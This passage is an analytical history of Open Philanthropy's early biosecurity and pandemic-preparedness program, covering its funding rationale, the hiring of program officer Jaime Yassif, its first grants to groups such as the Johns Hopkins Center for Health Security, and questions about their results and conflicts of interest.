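The staff hoped that a modest amount of private money could improve how governments spent far more. Berger put US government spending on biosecurity at about $5 billion in 2012, and Open Philanthropy planned to start with $10 million to $15 million a year. If $10 million in grants led officials to spend just 1 percent of the federal money better, the grants would improve the use of about $50 million, five times their cost. The gain would be less than $50 million, since that money was presumably doing some good already, but the grants could still be a bargain.

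Lempel told his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, that he thought private money could have this effect because government agencies often cannot fund political advocacy or take on very sensitive questions, and because outside groups can hold those agencies to account. He also thought that politicians neglect unlikely disasters and tend to prepare for a repeat of the last crisis. For example, an agency that develops a vaccine against a rare but terrible disease has to tell Congress every year that it has saved nobody, until the year the vaccine is needed.

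Lempel's best example was one of the project's first grants, about $300,000 to a panel of former policymakers who studied US biodefense. The panel had secured a meeting with Vice President Joe Biden and several hearings in Congress, which Lempel called early signs of great success. The meeting and hearings show that a small grant can help a group gain access to policymakers. But Lempel did not point to any budget that had changed as a result, and said he had not expected quick changes in policy. He had also worked for the funder whose grant he was assessing.

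He also gave a less encouraging example, the response to Zika. When the virus spread soon after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spent months asking Congress for more money, and Congress kept asking why the agency could not use the Ebola money instead. Lempel found this "really disillusioning", although he noted that Zika is not especially deadly and that lawmakers might act faster in a worse crisis. If Congress was that slow just after an epidemic had been in the news for months, a panel would probably struggle to persuade it with a report. Lempel saw this kind of neglect as a reason to fund advocates, though it also makes them likely to fail often.

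For the March 2015 ranking, Open Philanthropy's staff also had to consider whether Ebola might have drawn in so much new money that biosecurity no longer needed another funder. They found this hard to predict, but said they would be surprised if other funders soon took up most of the promising work. They expected Ebola mainly to change which parts of the field were crowded. Lempel's account partly supports them. More than two years later, he said there were many proposals to strengthen the World Health Organization's small outbreak response team, but nobody had yet carried them out.

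### One program for natural and engineered threats

The staff also believed that some of the same work would protect people against natural pandemics now and engineered ones later. This would make it easier to tell whether the work was succeeding, because people can see how well a better system for detecting outbreaks works on ordinary flu before a worse disease appears. The staff thought these visible benefits might make long-term work easier to sustain.

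They also worried that a program that depends on visible results might drift toward work that produces them and neglect the disasters it exists to prevent. They had no good way to compare a project that would help within five years with one that might help in thirty, and hoped a specialist could make such choices.

The two kinds of work overlap more in some projects than in others. Lempel wanted tests that can identify an unknown disease, and methods for making a vaccine quickly once scientists have a pathogen's genetic sequence. Both would help whether the disease came from a bat or a laboratory. Prevention projects overlap much less. Lempel gave a lower priority to keeping people away from wild animals, partly because it does almost nothing about engineered pathogens. Similarly, checking orders for synthetic DNA doesn't help against a virus that spreads from birds.

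Even in detection and response, success against common diseases may be a poor guide to how well a system would handle an unusual one. Lempel pointed out that doctors usually guess what a patient has and then test for that one disease, which works reasonably well for familiar infections but badly for a new one. He also worried that a disease people could pass on long before they felt ill might spread widely before any hospital noticed.

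Like the early investigators, Lempel thought natural pandemics were more likely for now but human-made ones were the greater long-term concern. The argument for covering both in a single program is strongest for general tools such as vaccine methods. It gives much less reason to expect that any good work on natural outbreaks will also reduce the worst risks.

### The search for a program officer

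The project had very few people at the start of 2015. Berger and Lempel worked mainly on choosing causes and hiring, and made a few grants. Nick Beckstead had just joined. David Roodman wrote long reviews of research. Karnofsky and Cari Tuna helped to choose causes and oversaw the work.

Lempel did much of the groundwork in biosecurity. He had studied at Yale Law School and worked for the Brookings Institution and for criminal justice groups. He had no scientific or medical training, and after a year or more on the subject he still called himself a novice. He went to conferences, got to know people in the field, and asked them who the project should hire. He admitted to Wiblin that this was awkward, because people want to please a funder and are slow to criticize. Some of the people whose advice he needed could also expect to apply to the new program officer for grants.

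Open Philanthropy had just completed a similar search in criminal justice reform, hiring the lawyer Chloe Cockburn. According to GiveWell's *The process of hiring our first cause-specific Program Officer* (2015), the staff distrusted interviews and tried to simulate working with candidates. They asked for samples of Cockburn's writing, spoke to eight people about her, and paid her for a ten-hour trial. They wanted someone who knew many parts of the field and could compare them. They didn't look for a particular strategy, because most candidates knew more about the field than they did. Over time, they expected their grants to depend less on their judgment of each project and more on their confidence in Cockburn.

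Open Philanthropy wanted a similar kind of person for biosecurity. Its *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* advertised for a recognized expert who would set the strategy and recommend grants. The budget would start at $10 million to $15 million a year and could grow well beyond that. Ideally, the candidate would have at least ten years of relevant experience, including five in a leadership role responsible for hard decisions about strategy and budgets, and would know the language and culture of medicine, public health, basic science, defense, counterterrorism and nonproliferation. The staff acknowledged that few people, if any, would meet every condition. The new officer would report to Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of GiveWell.

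The starting budget alone was several times the biosecurity spending of any foundation the staff had found. The person hired to lead the program would therefore have great influence over private funding in the field, and the staff had left open most of the questions about how to use that influence.

In March 2015 the staff hoped to be in the late stages of at least one big bet within six months. By September they had hired Cockburn and found someone to work on farm animal welfare, but they had nobody for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy admitted that this was partly because the staff had spent a large amount of time on AI, specifically on a grant of about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology. They later thought they could have spent less time on the grant, still recommended it, and made more progress on the biosecurity search.

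The AI grant was an odd result for a ranking that had put biosecurity first. It had a particular recipient and an opportunity open at the time, while the search had no fixed end, so it was easy to put off. The grant was also well below the $5 million the staff had set for a big bet.

### How AI moved ahead

AI had begun to rise as a priority before the March ranking. In January 2015 Lempel and another representative attended a Future of Life Institute conference on AI risk. Afterward, many experts called for research into the risks in an open letter, and Elon Musk then committed $10 million to fund such work. The staff were convinced that the cause was important, but wondered whether Musk's money had left room for another funder. This doubt helps explain why they gave AI and biosecurity the same risk rating but ranked biosecurity higher.

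In September 2016, Karnofsky described his change of mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had assumed that experts who ignored an important argument probably had good objections to it. The response to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and then the conference, persuaded him that many AI researchers had barely considered the question. During 2015 he also came to think that AI could transform the world sooner than he had expected.

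On April 29, 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that AI would be a major priority for the year. Daniel Dewey would work on it full time, and Karnofsky and Beckstead would give it significant time. Karnofsky also reported that someone had accepted the biosecurity job. He hoped to recommend at least $10 million in biosecurity grants over the next year, and set similar targets for criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. He set no target for AI, so it had moved ahead of biosecurity in senior staff time but not yet in planned grants.

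The following month, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky acknowledged that he saw few AI grants that were ready to make. He normally preferred causes with plenty of ready grants that took little staff time, because the project was shorter on staff than on money. He thought the stakes in AI were high enough to override that preference. Clear openings for grants had helped put biosecurity first in 2015, but AI became a priority a year later despite having few. Karnofsky wanted senior staff to spend time on the field so that they could find good grants later.

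In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, another post from May 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He doubted that most other dramatic changes were much more likely in that time, and named pandemics as the major exception. The comparison is uneven, because a pandemic is always a disaster, while he expected AI to do more good than harm. He still gave AI more attention, because he thought the difference between its best and worst outcomes was unusually large and because so few people were working on its dangers.

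### Jaime Yassif

Jaime Yassif started as the new program officer between the end of April and August 2016, more than a year after the staff had made the hire their top priority. According to Open Philanthropy's *New Team Members*, she had been a science and technology adviser at the US Department of Defense. She focused there on overseeing the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which helps other countries secure and destroy weapons of mass destruction. During the same period she worked at the Department of Health and Human Services on the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to help countries prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

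Yassif's experience suited a program meant to cover both natural disease and deliberate attacks. Lempel told Wiblin that people usually care about either public health or security, and rarely both. She also had a doctorate, according to a biography from NTI (2021), the security organization she later joined. The job posting had described experience in a senior role managing a budget as ideal but not required, and the announcement of her hiring didn't mention any.

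The staff had published a long account of Cockburn's strengths and their reservations about her, but they announced Yassif's appointment in a few lines, without a similar assessment. Readers therefore had much less information for judging the choice, although Yassif would make most of the decisions about how the project worked on biosecurity, its top-ranked catastrophic risk of 2015.

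## What did the first grants pay for, and what came of them?

Before Jaime Yassif arrived in mid-2016, the main biosecurity grant Open Philanthropy had recommended was for the panel of former policymakers that Lempel praised. By the end of March 2017, it had recommended six more biosecurity grants, worth about $24.7 million.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense | $300,000 | First meetings and report |
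| August 2016 | Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense | $1,300,000 | Advocacy through the end of 2017 |
| October 2016 | Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative | $2,744,000 | Three years of a training fellowship |
| November 2016 | Megan Palmer, Stanford University | $643,415 | Research on governing biotechnology |
| January 2017 | Center for Health Security | $16,000,000 | Three years of mostly unrestricted support |
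| Early 2017 | Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense | $500,000 | Addition to the August 2016 grant |
| March 2017 | Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security | $3,500,000 | Three years of general support |

In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky put the biosecurity total for 2016 at "a bit over $21 million", more than twice the $10 million he had hoped for. He included the Center for Health Security's grant, although Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) dates the award to January 2017. That grant made up about three quarters of the total, which would otherwise have been about $5 million. The total also included funding for the Emerging Leaders fellowship, which the Center runs, so about 88 percent of the money went to one think tank.

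### The Study Panel

Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, a former secretary of homeland security, led the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. Its members questioned experts at four meetings and then recommended changes to US policy. By February 2015 the panel had raised about $125,000, well under half of what it needed, and had delayed its third meeting. All of its early money came from the biodefense industry. Open Philanthropy guessed that without further help the panel would have canceled its last two meetings and tried to publish a limited report. For most of the later grants, it was less clear what would have happened without the money.

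The staff also hoped to learn from the panel how a large group of experts would rank biosecurity policies, because they did not think they knew enough to do it themselves. But they knew that a similar effort had seemingly changed little. This was the 2011 report that gave the United States failing grades, which GiveWell had cited in its shallow investigation. The panel also focused on defending one country, and cared more than Open Philanthropy did about agents such as anthrax, which can kill many people but does not spread from person to person.

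The panel published 33 recommendations in 2015. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support in August 2016, its staff thought the panel had probably already influenced policy. A House defense bill and a Senate bill both contained language that matched two of the panel's three main proposals, for a White House council to coordinate biodefense and for a national strategy. John Brennan, the director of the CIA, had cited the panel's work in a speech. The final defense act, which became law that December, required a national biodefense strategy, and the Trump administration published one in September 2018.

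This is probably the most concrete result connected with the first grants, but it is hard to say how much credit the panel deserves. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that someone might have introduced such legislation anyway, but thought it was reasonable to credit the panel because the legislation matched its specific proposals. Yassif had assessed the panel's influence using materials from the panel's own staff.

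### The $16 million grant

Open Philanthropy wanted the Center for Health Security to help fill two gaps. Hardly anyone in biosecurity had recently worked on global catastrophic risks, and the field as a whole had little independent policy research or advocacy. The Center planned to spend about a third of its total funding and staff time on catastrophic risks, and the rest on general health security and preparedness. Open Philanthropy accepted this split because many systems, such as disease surveillance and drug distribution, are useful against outbreaks of any size. Stopping an epidemic early can also keep it from becoming a catastrophe.

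The grant came to about $5.3 million a year, as much as the Center's entire previous budget. Yet the staff expected that budget to rise only to about $8 million, an increase of about $2.7 million. Their rough breakdown of the grant explains the difference:

| Use of the money | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Staff time, so that the Center could stop taking on less valuable projects | About $1.5 million |
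| Partial replacement of unrestricted money from UPMC, its former home | About $1.3 million |
| New staff | $1 million to $1.3 million |
| Direct project costs | $1.2 million to $1.5 million |

The first two lines, which add up to about $2.8 million, did not make the Center larger. One replaced income that it had lost when it moved to Johns Hopkins, and the other let it give up income from contracts it did not much want. The remaining two lines add up to between $2.2 million and $2.8 million, which fits the expected increase. So roughly half of the grant paid for growth, and the other half changed what existing staff worked on. That second half may have been just as valuable if the contracts they gave up were as unimportant as the staff believed.

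Open Philanthropy named several risks. The Center gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did, and might choose different projects. Some of the work might be controversial, and any organization can run into trouble when it expands quickly. The staff were also unsure about the Center's influence. They thought it had been strong in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but saw less clear evidence of influence in recent years, which they blamed on tight budgets, dependence on government contracts and declining official interest in the subject.

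This explanation supported making the grant, because money could solve the first two problems. If officials had simply lost interest, a better-funded think tank might not have persuaded them either. Yassif talked with the Center's leaders several times, read what they sent her and asked other experts about their work, but the staff had not exhaustively reviewed the Center's publications or its policy record.

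### Training and research

The fellowship takes about 28 people a year, mostly early in their careers, and introduces them to one another and to senior experts across the field. The Department of Defense had paid for its first five years but did not plan to renew its support. Open Philanthropy understood that this had nothing to do with the program's quality. The new grant kept the program going and added activities for former fellows. Open Philanthropy wrote on its page about the fellowship, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, that a shortage of experts would limit how fast it could expand the field.

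Palmer's grant was much smaller. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2016), one of her projects was a study of iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering. She wanted to know how to make young scientists take safety seriously throughout their careers.

The Georgetown center had four experts, who depended mainly on US government contracts. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2017), the grant would free slightly over half of the core staff's time for policy research. They planned to study how countries respond to biological attacks and how to build good laboratory networks. They also planned to audit the Global Health Security Agenda, through which donors were spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Open Philanthropy knew of no independent analysis of how the Agenda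 used its money. Yassif, who was now funding this audit, had helped to build the Agenda while working in government.

Private money partly replaced government money at the Center, the fellowship and Georgetown. That can make researchers freer to criticize officials and choose their own subjects. It also means the grants paid for less new work than their size suggests.

### Priorities after the first grants

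Karnofsky wrote that the program had begun with "shovel-ready" grants to organizations that the staff already knew, and only then spent time on setting priorities more systematically. For the near term, it settled on three:

- assessing the risks
- managing the dangers that come with advances in biotechnology, as it spreads around the world and becomes easier to use
- building up independent policy research and advocacy

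Most of the money had already gone to the third. This order is easy to defend if the first recipients would have deserved support under almost any strategy, and the staff seem to have believed this of the Center. But it also meant they recommended over $21 million before working out which risks worried them most.

Open Philanthropy published its first systematic investigation of medical research in April 2018. It found that few funders were supporting broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many viruses, and it planned to fund them. Research on diagnostic tests seemed highly crowded and vaccine research was generally crowded too, though Lempel had singled out new tests and faster vaccines as promising areas a year earlier.

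### How large is a global catastrophe?

The Center's staff coined the term "global catastrophic biological risk" and published a working definition in July 2017, together with ten commentaries by other experts. The term refers to the risk of a sudden, extraordinary and widespread disaster that governments and companies together could not control, whether caused by a natural disease, a deliberate attack or an organism that escaped from a laboratory. The definition, reprinted in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2017 Annual Report* (2017), sets no minimum number of deaths.

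In a talk, Claire Zabel (2017), who worked on catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, defined such a catastrophe more specifically as an event that would kill or severely impair a larger share of humanity than either world war or the 1918 influenza. The influenza killed a share of humanity equal to roughly 225 million to 375 million people in 2017. She excluded Ebola and Zika because neither seemed able to bring down civilization.

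Others set different thresholds. Lewis, in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, suggested the death of about a tenth of humanity. Yassif later used a definition based on consequences. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2023), she, Korol and Kane described events that could severely damage human civilization and might threaten its long-term survival. COVID-19, which they called a "warning shot", falls well short of all the numerical thresholds.

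Zabel thought deliberate attacks were the greatest danger at this scale, followed by laboratory accidents and then natural disease. Like Berger, she relied partly on humanity's record of survival. She also knew of only one confirmed case of a disease driving a mammal species to extinction, and she thought modern medicine should help. She admitted that deliberate attacks had little precedent either, and that global travel might make a natural disease more dangerous than in the past. Her ranking therefore depended largely on what she expected biotechnology to make possible.

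This was a change of emphasis from 2015, when natural pandemics had helped put biosecurity first because they were the more certain threat. The new emphasis gives a funder less reason to value work on ordinary outbreaks.

It also set Open Philanthropy apart from the people it funded. Zabel said that until very recently it had been almost taboo in the field to discuss events that kill more than a million people, and that she and her colleagues struggled to find anyone who wanted to work on them. She partly blamed the lack of money, because researchers who needed funding had to show that their work was relevant to common, smaller outbreaks.

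### What the grants produced

In 2017, the first year of its large grant, the Center had 23 active projects, published 36 peer-reviewed articles and held 34 meetings and briefings for policymakers. More than 120 people applied for the fellowship. These figures do not measure any effect on policy, and there are no matching figures for earlier years.

The Center's staff studied technologies that might limit a catastrophic outbreak, including rapid tests and inexpensive ventilators, both of which were in short supply when COVID-19 arrived. In May 2018, the Center warned that preparedness work relied too heavily on a historical list of pathogens and overlooked agents that nobody had yet identified (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2018). The virus that caused COVID-19 was unknown at the time. The Center's researchers were asking good questions, but there is little sign that governments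 acted on their answers in time.

The idea of catastrophic biological risk also spread slowly. *Risk communication strategies for the very worst of cases*, a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security project from 2017 and 2018, still described it as a concern of a limited set of scientists and organizations, mainly in Europe and the United States.

In his review of 2016, Karnofsky wrote that he could not yet point to any tangible impact from the year's biosecurity grants, most of which were only months old. He could in criminal justice reform, where one grantee had helped to pass an Illinois law that it expected to reduce the prison population by about 3,000. A year later, Open Philanthropy reported "hints of impact" in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but not in biosecurity. It repeated this in its review of 2018, according to *Open Phil's 2019 progress & plans update* (Griffes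 2019). The staff described those two causes as the ones where their giving was most mature and near-term, so the omission is only weak evidence against the biosecurity grants.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave the Study Panel another $2,588,162 over two years. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff had listed questions for judging the panel's success, such as whether the government had adopted its main recommendations and whether the biodefense budget had grown. They published no answers to these questions with the renewal, and referred readers to the reasoning behind the earlier grants.

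In September 2019, the Center received $20,192,755 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's page for that renewal, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*. This included funding for the fellowship and was about 8 percent more than the two earlier grants combined. The renewals show that Open Philanthropy's staff were satisfied, but are not independent evidence of results.

Nobody outside the funder and its grantees seems to have published an evaluation of these first grants. The COVID-19 pandemic was an obvious occasion for one, since the Center had meant to spend two thirds of its effort on general preparedness. Yassif and her co-authors wrote in 2023 that the world had been "woefully unprepared", but they were arguing for further work and did not assess what earlier grants had achieved. In March 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reported "material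 signs of our impact in the world" from early grants, but it covered all of the funder's causes.

Outsiders would also have trouble judging some of this work. Zabel wanted researchers who were comfortable keeping their findings private, because a detailed public account of how to cause a catastrophe could help someone cause one. This precaution is sensible, but it means donors and critics have to take more on trust.

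By May 2024, the program had grown to more than 120 grants worth over $200 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. In 2026, Coefficient Giving invited proposals for work to prevent engineered biological threats and to respond to them if prevention fails. This continues the shift already visible in Zabel's talk.

### One funder and familiar people

Open Philanthropy wanted to make the Center less dependent on government contracts so that it could speak more candidly. But a grant of $5.3 million a year would supply about two thirds of an $8 million budget, so the Center would still depend heavily on one source, though one that attached fewer conditions.

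This worry is stronger because the staff planned to work with the Center to identify projects, and so were not especially concerned that it might choose different priorities. That arrangement may be good for a funder with a clear goal, but a think tank that relies on one donor for most of its income will find that donor's suggestions hard to refuse. The Center was exposed to cuts in that funding. In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $10 million over three years, about half as much per year as the 2019 grant.

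A reasonable reply is that the Center had few other places to seek funding. Zabel said that biosecurity had been short of money for a long time, that many people had left the field and that young people found it very hard to enter. The Center also kept other funders, including nine US government bodies and four other foundations in 2017.

A separate problem is that Yassif had been a fellow of the Emerging Leaders program in 2012, and four years later Open Philanthropy gave her opinion as one of its reasons for funding it. The staff disclosed this on the grant page. They also cited the program's strong reputation throughout the field, but the field was so small that this reputation partly reflected the views of people she knew. On the other hand, Open Philanthropy had set out to hire someone with wide contacts and to trust that person's judgment. A program officer with no ties to the main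 organizations would have known much less about them. A different investigator, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, handled the Center's 2019 renewal, so its support did not rest on Yassif's opinion alone.

Yassif's next job was at one of the grantees. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded $6 million over three years to the biosecurity program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organization where she had once worked. Yassif had investigated the grant and had particular confidence in the program's new head, Elizabeth Cameron. NTI received a further $1.9 million in November 2018, according to Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative* grant page. When NTI announced the new funding, it said Yassif would join as a senior fellow to carry out the projects the money would fund.

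Such moves are common where few people have the right expertise, and funding an expert's work in a new post can be a good use of money. But a program officer still has a conflict of interest if she discusses a job with an organization while she can influence its funding. How serious the conflict was here depends on when those discussions began and who decided on the second grant.

By the time she left, Yassif had recommended about $40 million in grants. Her biography, NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, says they "rebuilt the field". It mentions new programs at several think tanks, work in China and India, a pandemic exercise named Clade X, and the Global Health Security Index, which rates how well countries can handle outbreaks. This description comes from her former employer, but most of the items are specific enough to check.

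Yassif later defended the breadth of this approach in an interview with Wiblin, after COVID-19 had spread. She disagreed with some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. They wanted to identify one measure 100 or 1,000 times better than the others and spend almost everything on it. She doubted that anyone could identify such a measure in advance, and preferred several layers of defense, beginning with the largest gaps. Her grants did cover many kinds of work, from training to laboratory networks. But in 2016 most of the money went through one organization, the Center, so misjudging it would have affected nearly the whole program.
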